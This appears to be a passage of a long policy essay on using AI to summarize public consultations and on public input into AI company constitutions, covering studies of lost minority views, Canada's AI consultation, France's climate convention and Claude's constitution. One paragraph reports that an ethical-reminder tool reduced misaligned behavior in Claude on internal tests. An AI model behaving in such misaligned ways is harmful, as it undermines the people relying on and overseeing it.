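Public consultations involve far more people than a group of five. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay defending the approach, suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for clusters of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Participants could inspect the statements at each level, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. However, if 100 people share an objection and one of them sits at each table, the objection could be treated as one person's eccentricity at every table and disappear at the first step. The essay warns that in large groups, aiming for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

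Other researchers have tried to reduce the work for participants. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people, because even with an AI mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on AI safety policy. Their 746 participants helped divide a budget among safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by briefing an AI agent that spoke for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy.

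People preferred the agents to the single AI, but most preferred taking part themselves. On average, using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants in the direct discussion talked with four AI agents, so the study does not show how agents compare with a conversation among people.

In earlier simulations, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group gives each priority 25 percent, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. People scored higher when they told their agents to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures. A participant who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore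 have more influence than one who does not.

Some researchers simulate the participants too. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this with six recent models, including two versions of GPT-6, by comparing them with a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real people. Among the real participants who took a side, 57% favored resuming construction at the start and 59% at the end. In the simulated panels, the starting share ranged from 29% to 89%, and all six panels ended with a majority against. The results were much the same when the simulated citizens could not see each other's arguments, so the changes in opinion were mostly not due to persuasion. The real panel had three days with experts and moderators,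 which the simulation lacked, but this cannot explain why the starting opinions were wrong. Anthis and colleagues had a related problem, because their simulated people accepted almost any written policy, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Jang and colleagues think such simulations may still be useful for finding arguments, though they did not test this.

### Which opinions go missing

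The test closest to an organizer's task comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* The researchers asked ten questions on technology, social media and public policy, each to a different group of 300 Americans. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was.

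The raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarized. A low rating for representation could therefore mean that the summary left out a view, or that none of the 300 contributors had expressed it.

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers checked whether a language model could supply them. The ratings from general-purpose models never had a correlation above 0.4 with the human ratings on any of the four qualities, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A small model that the researchers trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48 on average. Nobody knows how high this figure could go, because only one person judged each summary against each opinion, and two people with the same view might disagree about whether a summary captured it.

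The trained judge then scored summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 but not beyond that, so a consultation with thousands of answers may gain little from giving them all to a model at once.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. To identify minorities, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and separately used software to find answers unlike others on the same side or topic. The two methods identified almost entirely different people. One person who felt in the minority valued AI as a place to talk about post-traumatic stress without being judged, though many others also mentioned emotional support. Another person did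 not feel in the minority but had a very unusual use for AI, which was help with fermenting kombucha.

People who felt they were in a minority and people who gave unusual answers both scored lower for representation. For those who felt they were in a minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on the tariffs question, or about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 on the AI question. The gaps for people who gave unusual answers were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap almost vanished, so small group size alone does not explain it.

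All of these gaps depend on the trained judge. The researchers compared its rankings of five models with people's rankings, and the two agreed least on representation, the quality in question here. Five models are also too few for a reliable check. The direction of the result is believable because it appeared for most models under both definitions, but 0.08 is only a rough measure of the loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may lose less, since larger models generally did better, but size helped only modestly.

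### Canada's consultation on AI

A real consultation is harder to assess because nobody has asked the participants what they think of the summary. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) used software to compare official summaries with public comments on Canada's AI strategy. The government received over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. It used language models to classify the responses, had staff review the work at several stages, and drew on the results to draft its report. Mahajan studied two topics, each with a six-sentence summary.

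Mahajan's main measure is coverage, the similarity between a person's comment and the closest sentence in the summary. Software calculates this by converting each comment and each summary sentence into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. An invented example with five people and a two-sentence summary shows how this works.

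| Comment | Similarity to "Schools should teach AI skills" | Similarity to "People fear losing their jobs" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Teach AI in every school" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "Retrain workers before their jobs go" | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "Teachers need AI training too" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "AI will replace people like me" | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| "I don't trust any of it" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

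The average is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the cut-off, one standard deviation below the average, is 0.42. The last person, at 0.30, is excluded. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by 0.20, the cut-off would rise to 0.62, and the last person, now at 0.50, would still be excluded. The measure can identify who fares worst, but it is a poor guide to how good a summary is.

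This matters for Mahajan's headline figures.

| Measure | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analyzed | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| People excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random comments | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Summary's key phrases found in the comments | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Comments' key phrases found in the summary | 13.2% | 18.2% |

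In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of cases are more than one standard deviation below the average. Exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are therefore roughly what this definition would produce for almost any summary.

The comparison with six random comments is more informative, since a summary should cover more people than six comments do. But the random comments may have had an advantage over single official sentences, because each could combine answers to up to three questions and was written in the same style as other comments.

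Mahajan also argues that the gap between the last two rows is "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any short summary of a long text will show such a gap. If an editor faithfully picks ten phrases out of 100, all ten come from the participants and 90 are missing.

His strongest evidence is that exclusion rates varied widely when he grouped the comments by content. The rate was 88.1% in a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, 78.6% among critics of how schools adopt technology, and zero in the groups about workforce skills and about building public trust in AI. Short comments also had lower coverage, and people excluded on one topic were much more likely to be excluded on the other.

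Mahajan concludes that the summaries filtered out dissent, and he calls the result "manufactured consensus". Some of his own figures complicate this. The summaries excluded only 0.7% of people in a group skeptical of AI in education, but half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. The summary on trust also mentioned strong skepticism. But coverage mostly reflects a comment's topic, and a summary can mention a topic while getting people's opinion of it wrong. One summary reported that people had emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training, while the closest comments called for the humanities to replace AI-focused training altogether.

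The study also can't show that language models caused the losses, because officials wrote the final text and there was no version made without AI to compare it with.

### Objections that disappear from debates

A summary can include every participant's topic and still misrepresent how much they disagreed. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in summaries that two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, wrote of two European Parliament debates.

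Each proposal has a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. Supporting arguments raise it and opposing ones lower it. Each argument starts with a weight of 0.2, but further arguments on the same side add progressively less, so three together weigh 0.488. A proposal with three arguments on each side stays at 0.5. If a summary keeps all three supporting arguments but only one objection, the supporting side outweighs the other by 0.288. Half of that difference is added to 0.5, raising the strength to 0.64. A summary can therefore make an evenly contested proposal look popular even if every argument in it is genuine.

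One real proposal called for the EU to continue its program to improve regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slightly more opposition than support. The strength rose to 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and to 0.89 in Haiku's, which kept only one direct objection. A standard test of how similar texts are in meaning gave the two models nearly identical scores, so an organizer relying on that test would have missed the difference.

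This demonstration covered two debates, and a model also identified the arguments. In a separate test, Haiku classified only 68% of pairs of arguments correctly, though human experts also often disagreed. The instructions asked for a "comprehensive summary" and did not mention preserving the balance of opinion. Adding that instruction would be an easy improvement to test.

### Choosing statements instead of rewriting them

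Publishing a short list of statements in participants' own words is one way to avoid a model's paraphrases. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) takes this approach, partly because model-written summaries underrepresent minorities. Someone still has to decide what makes a list representative, and *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) gives two definitions that can conflict.

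Under one definition of representation, groups get space in proportion to their size. Under another, as many people as possible should find at least one statement they approve of. Suppose 100 people choose four statements. Sixty agree on several statements about privacy, 20 want better access for disabled people, and two groups of ten each want something else. Under the first definition, a group needs a quarter of the people to be guaranteed a place, so it guarantees the 60 at least two places but does not guarantee any to the other groups. The second definition gives each group one place, so the 60 get no more than a group of ten. Either list could include the statement on access, which would have failed the test of agreement across groups that Anthropic used in 2023.

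In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), researchers ranked comments about campus protests and required the top ones to represent every sufficiently large group that agreed on something. This made the selection more representative without making it less civil or otherwise lowering the quality of the conversation.

However, a list of quotations cannot provide a compromise. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an experiment that combined the two approaches. GPT-4, now an old model, wrote several new statements instead of one, and 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

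### The dispute over machine-written summaries

Defenders of AI mediation argue that it can handle more opinions than human mediators can. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that the Habermas Machine wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes for only five opinions and could not have managed a thousand. Without a machine summary, even an imperfect one, most comments may go unread. A machine can also apply the same voting rule to every group, and people can inspect and change that rule. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did.

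Consistency is less of an advantage if the model consistently misreads the same people. The essay acknowledges that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to express themselves. It suggests letting participants see and correct the predictions.

As with the values cards, participants' approval is weak evidence that a summary is faithful, since people can like a summary that omits their main point. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), though it supports the technology, also calls for testing the quality of deliberation rather than users' satisfaction.

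Lazar and Manuali would object even to a perfectly accurate summary. They argue that people should keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, because some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and settling deep disagreements requires fair, transparent procedures. Correctly predicting how someone would vote is not the same as that person voting. They also note that summarizing, taken to its limit, is a way of making decisions, since it turns many views into one. They are more hopeful about using models to help people find information and hold leaders to account.

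*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, a machine that searches for the most widely acceptable wording has the wrong goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it.

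But the participants in their experiments never had to answer each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. A consultation on how AI should behave especially needs those people's views, and a better summary can't recover them if they decline to take part.

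## What organizers owe participants after a consultation

An organizer can represent participants faithfully and still ignore what they said. In January 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, tried to rule this out by promising to pass on the proposals of a citizens' assembly "without filter". A year later the members met again and graded his government's response.

### France's promise to its climate convention

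The Citizens' Convention on Climate began in October 2019. Its 150 members were drawn by lot from a panel of 255,000 people, according to a deputy's question in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. They sought socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron had promised to put the proposals to a referendum, submit them to a vote in parliament or enact them directly by regulation, according to *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), an analysis by Réseau Action Climat, a network of French climate groups.

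"Without filter" in his promise could only describe what the government put forward, because a president cannot make parliament pass a bill unchanged.

In June 2020 the members delivered 149 proposals. Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), by researchers who watched the debates, reports that the convention strongly emphasized consensus, "leaving little room for expressing dissent". The government therefore probably learned little about which proposals had divided the members.

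The government then changed some of the convention's proposals. The convention had wanted to make ecocide, meaning grave damage to the environment, a crime, but Natura Sciences (2021) reports that the government reduced it to a lesser offense. The members had also asked for all employees to get an allowance for sustainable travel. According to Réseau Action Climat, lawmakers raised the existing allowance from €400 to €500 without extending it to everyone, and it reached fewer than 1% of employees.

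At the end of February 2021, 120 of the 150 members met by video and graded the government's response in a vote. Natura Sciences reports their average grades.

| What the members graded | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Whether the government's decisions would bring France close to the 40% target | 2.5 |
| How the government had taken up their proposals overall | 3.3 |
| The new offense of ecocide | 2.7 |
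| Limits on the harm from air travel | 2.8 |
| Adding climate change to the first article of the French constitution | 6.1 |
| Whether the convention had been useful against climate change | 6 |
| Whether citizens' conventions improve democracy in France | 7.7 |

The government counted 75 proposals as carried out and 71 as under way. That makes 146, so by its own count it was keeping its promise in full.

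Both sides may have been honest. The government counted the proposals it had acted on, while the members judged whether its actions would be enough. Raising a travel allowance by €100 for fewer than one employee in a hundred is some progress, but it will do almost nothing for emissions. If Macron had made a more exact promise, such as to submit each text unchanged or publish a reason for every change, the two sides could at least have argued about the same thing.

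The members could also take their complaints to the National Assembly, where a committee invited them to speak about the climate bill, which contained about forty of the measures. At the hearing, convention member Agnès Catoire thanked the deputies for postponing their work on the bill and the deadline for amendments, because the convention had not yet held its final session (Assemblée nationale, 2021). The members' verdict could therefore reach people who had the power to change the bill.

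Adrien Heinzelmeier, a citizen outside the convention, apparently got no answer when he asked the government about the "without filter" promise. He asked through Paula Forteza, a deputy who submitted questions on behalf of the public. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021), the question appeared in May 2021, Forteza renewed it the following January, and it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022.

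### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic made no such promise to the public about the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. The other authors are three more people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors.

Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback. For later versions, it expects to consult more experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. In the acknowledgments, Anthropic names fifteen outside reviewers. Two are Catholic clergy: Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology, and Brendan McGuire, a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and math. Anthropic does not record there what the reviewers advised or whether it followed their advice.

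Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes a wider set of conversations, in which the company's staff met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped these meetings "might inform" its work on Claude, including the constitution and the choice of behaviors to test.

One meeting had already led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar might help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before a consequential action. Misaligned behavior became markedly less common on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came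 from the reminder and how much from pausing.

This is a good example of outsiders influencing a company's research. But Anthropic's staff thought of the tool themselves, so they did not have to accept or refuse anyone's request. The company does not name the groups in its post or report any disagreement with them.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no say in its constitution. She wrote in August 2026 that a small internal team had produced it with help from the model and "a handful of outside experts", much as Anthropic had written the previous one. She thinks the company's 2023 experiment and its interviews with users have already shown that public input can work, and that the company lacks only the will to use it.

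Landemore is similarly disappointed with OpenAI. She advised its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI program, which funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public about AI. The moral graph came out of this program. In her view, the program "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support."

Landemore is kinder to Meta, which has run three Community Forums. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta organized it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team. In 2023 and 2024, more than 1,000 people per forum discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore says these forums proved that public deliberation can work on a large scale.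 She wants Meta to replace one-off pilots with a permanent global institution.

Her criticism is mostly about size and permanence. She says how many people Meta consulted but mentions no decision the company changed as a result. A company can ignore a hundred million people as easily as a thousand unless something obliges it to respond.

### The case for the company as author

Coherence is a reason to have a few people at a company write the document, but they could still show a draft to the public. Carlsmith, speaking for himself, argues that a single text makes its writers consider a model's whole character at once and notice where its commitments conflict. Without one, different teams in a large company may each settle a different part of the model's behavior. The 2026 constitution also explains its reasons at length, because Anthropic now thinks models need to understand why they should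 behave in a certain way, and nobody could assemble such an explanation from votes on separate sentences.

Safety is a stronger reason. Users can adjust much of Claude's behavior, but they cannot switch off its refusal to help build biological weapons. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to put human oversight above its other values for now, because training may have given it flawed values that nobody has noticed. On safety questions, the company's official decision-making processes "get the final say". Members of the public might vote to relax a safety rule without knowing what it protects against.

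Most of the constitution covers less dangerous matters, though, such as how frankly Claude should talk to people. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) discusses a way to separate these from the more dangerous ones. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed a common "kernel" for all AI constitutions, which might require models to obey the law, be honest, accept correction and refrain from causing mass destruction. Companies, and perhaps one day individuals, could then write different constitutions on top of it. Organizers could likewise exclude a short list of safety rules from a public vote and tell participants so at the start.

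Because Anthropic wrote the constitution, it is also clear who is responsible for it. If something in the text makes Claude behave badly, Anthropic cannot blame a thousand anonymous voters. Carlsmith adds that because the text is published, people would notice and could protest a bad change, such as replacing it with an order to do whatever Anthropic's chief executive says.

It is harder to tell who inside the company is responsible. Carlsmith describes how Anthropic makes decisions about the constitution as "pretty informal", with discussions, an organization chart and "final deciders". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz would like Anthropic to commit to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. This would take the company very little effort, and it could extend the commitment to its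 outside reviewers.

Carlsmith calls it "not remotely acceptable" for companies to shape such powerful systems so quickly and on such thin evidence. He would rather have elected governments provide democratic control than "something like a focus group", because elections and legislation are the most tested way of expressing what the public wants. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the contrary view, that randomly chosen citizens can draw on the public's varied knowledge while avoiding the polarization of ordinary politics. Carlsmith concedes that even a vigorous US democracy would leave out most of the people affected, since they live in other countries.

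### Proposals that would bind organizers

Landemore proposes a global consultation in three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. The models would draft a short statement within months, showing where regions disagree. In the second, people would discuss the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. She suggests that the United Nations convene it.

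Participants could therefore object to the first draft, and people in the later tiers could overturn it. The final text would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore expects governments and companies that ignored it to damage their reputations and perhaps lose access to shared safety research and computer chips. But the governments and companies that control the chips would have to impose that last penalty, possibly on each other.

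The first tier is also the least certain to be faithful. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they gave up. Her best evidence that the tier can work is Anthropic's 2023 experiment, but there people, rather than models, merged the participants' statements.

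A more modest plan has a better chance of being enforced. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained on each constitution behave and could call the council together if a constitution became outdated.

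The council would choose among finished texts, so no organizer would need to condense its members' remarks into rules. The power to shape the result would move to whoever wrote the texts and the training materials. Members of the public could submit a rival constitution, but only with 100,000 signatures. Someone who objected to a single clause would have to persuade the council or wait for the next council, which could amend or replace the text. A small group might also have nobody on the council. In a purely random draw, a group making up 2% of the population would be left out about 13% of the time.

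Companies could still train other models differently, so the chatbot most people use might not change. Frazier expects large businesses to ask for the approved constitutions too, which would extend the council's influence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticizes Anthropic for exempting the models it deploys to the US military from Claude's constitution, and a rule about federal contracts could cover those models. But the government would be both the customer and the enforcer, and might want to exempt itself.

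Frazier's use of contracts fits US law fairly well. McMullan and Frazier argue that constitutions contain speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law that forced a company to add a political value to its constitution would probably fail in court. The government has more freedom when it decides what to buy. It can probably require companies to disclose plain facts, such as whether a constitution contains a certain kind of provision. By the same reasoning, a law could perhaps require a company to publish how many public proposals it received and rejected, but could not make it describe its consultation as fair.

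In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to consult citizens, sets standards for governments that use AI to summarize what people tell them. A summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace it back to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it. There should also be a clear connection between what people said and what the government decides.

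These standards would suit AI companies just as well, and they give the right to object to participants, who have the best reason to use it. Whether an objection has any effect depends on who adopts the standards. If a company adopts them voluntarily, the company itself decides whether a participant's complaint is justified.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests enforcing such standards through independent testing. Testers would check whether an AI summarizer protects dissenting and uncommon views as well as human summarizers do, and public consultations could not use a tool that failed. No established international standard for these tools exists yet, but Weinberg thinks the OECD, which already evaluates deliberative processes, could help write one.

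### What a company can do alone

A company does not need to wait for any of these plans. It can decide today to do everything in the middle column below.

| Duty | What the company can do alone | What needs an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the edits | Release each version and say who changed it | Check that the record is complete |
| Give reasons | Answer the proposals it rejects | Require an answer by a fixed date |
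| Publish dissent | Print minority views and advice it overruled | Test whether its summaries lose them |
| Report back | Tell participants what became of their statements and ask them to grade the result | Impose a consequence for a bad grade |

Anthropic published its edits in 2023 and OpenAI published reasons for its refusals in 2025, so both practices are realistic. Reporting back to each participant is rarer. Weinberg recommends showing participants how an AI system categorized their input and letting them flag mistakes.

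Such a report to the woman who wanted a chatbot to give her father straight answers about his pills could be very short. The organizers might tell her that they had split her statement in two, that the half about straight answers had missed the cut-off, and that the half about condescension had become part of a principle on respect. They would quote the principle and give her two weeks to object. She would see at once that it left out medicines. She could not veto it, but if fifty other people made the same complaint, the organizers would have good evidence that they had merged too much.

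Software could write most of these reports from the organizer's records. Organizers can also contact participants again, even without knowing their names, as OpenAI did when it brought back most of its original participants for its follow-up survey. OpenAI could have asked them to grade its decisions, using grades like those the French members gave.

Participants also need a text they can understand. Askell and colleagues wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, and say they put precision ahead of accessibility. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic thought the text was inaccessible to the public, it should have produced an accessible version. A plain summary could distort the text, but readers could check it against the original.

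Anthropic has invited outsiders to critique Claude's constitution, and some have done so. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues for the Integrity Institute, recommends tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. The proposal is specific enough that Anthropic could accept or reject it in a paragraph. An invitation to comment would be more useful if organizers also promised to reply.

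### What needs someone outside the company

The company can stop performing any of these duties. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board recalls that Facebook told investors in 2012 that it had been built "to accomplish a social mission". The board doubts that good intentions will restrain a company once it is competing for profit.

The board, which Meta created to review decisions about what users may post, has faced this problem itself, and Frazier thinks it has struggled. Its members are mostly prominent lawyers, former policymakers and representatives of civil society groups, without a direct connection to users, and it cannot handle the number of appeals it receives. Facebook had earlier let users vote on some of its policies, but that experiment failed because too few took part. An outside body therefore needs enough staff to answer the people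 who come to it, and a way for ordinary users to become members.

An auditor also needs to be independent of the company it checks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access to their systems as employees. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if the labs both engage them and define the limits they check. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments. Their subject is the pace of AI development, but participants in a consultation would have the same reason to doubt an auditor hired by the organizer.

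Weinberg wants independent auditors to help organizers record how they weighed or discarded each contribution, and to compare the results with later decisions. Public bodies that buy AI tools often have a contractual right to audit them, but Weinberg says they routinely waive it or use it poorly. Unless someone pays for the auditors and reads their reports, the right to an audit will achieve as little as Heinzelmeier's right to ask a question.

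### Whether advice without power is worth giving

Frazier shares the worry about "participation washing" that Beltoft and colleagues raised. Noveck similarly writes that listening without acting can become a performance and leave people more cynical. On this view, a company that consults the public but keeps all the power may be worse than one that never asks, because it gains the appearance of public approval for decisions it would have made anyway. Companies have a motive to seek that appearance when so few people trust them to decide how AI develops.

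The usual reply is that non-binding advice can still change decisions. France's convention provides some support for this, since its work led to dozens of measures in the climate bill, though many were weaker than the members wanted. A source at the environment ministry said the government had openly acknowledged its differences with the convention on ecocide.

The members' grades are also evidence against the prediction of cynicism, at least about consultation itself. The members gave the government low grades but gave their highest grade to citizens' conventions as a way of improving democracy. They seem to have blamed the government for the result without losing faith in conventions. However, they had devoted seventeen months to this one, and the 30 who missed the last meeting may have been less enthusiastic.

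The evidence from AI companies is weaker. Anthropic added one principle from the public in 2024, and OpenAI clarified a rule about political content, but neither change appears to have required the company to give up anything it wanted. Advice has clearly had an effect when an organizer does something it had not planned to do or drops a plan.

Outsiders can tell whether a consultation changed the organizer's mind only if they know what the organizer intended beforehand. OpenAI had said before its survey that it hoped to allow erotica for adults, so readers can tell that participants' support for the idea did not change the company's mind. Anthropic next plans to consult legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. It could publish the passages of the constitution it wants to discuss with them, along with its current view, and mark the changes afterwards. If the company never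 changes its position, the people it invites to the following round will at least know that before they agree to take part.
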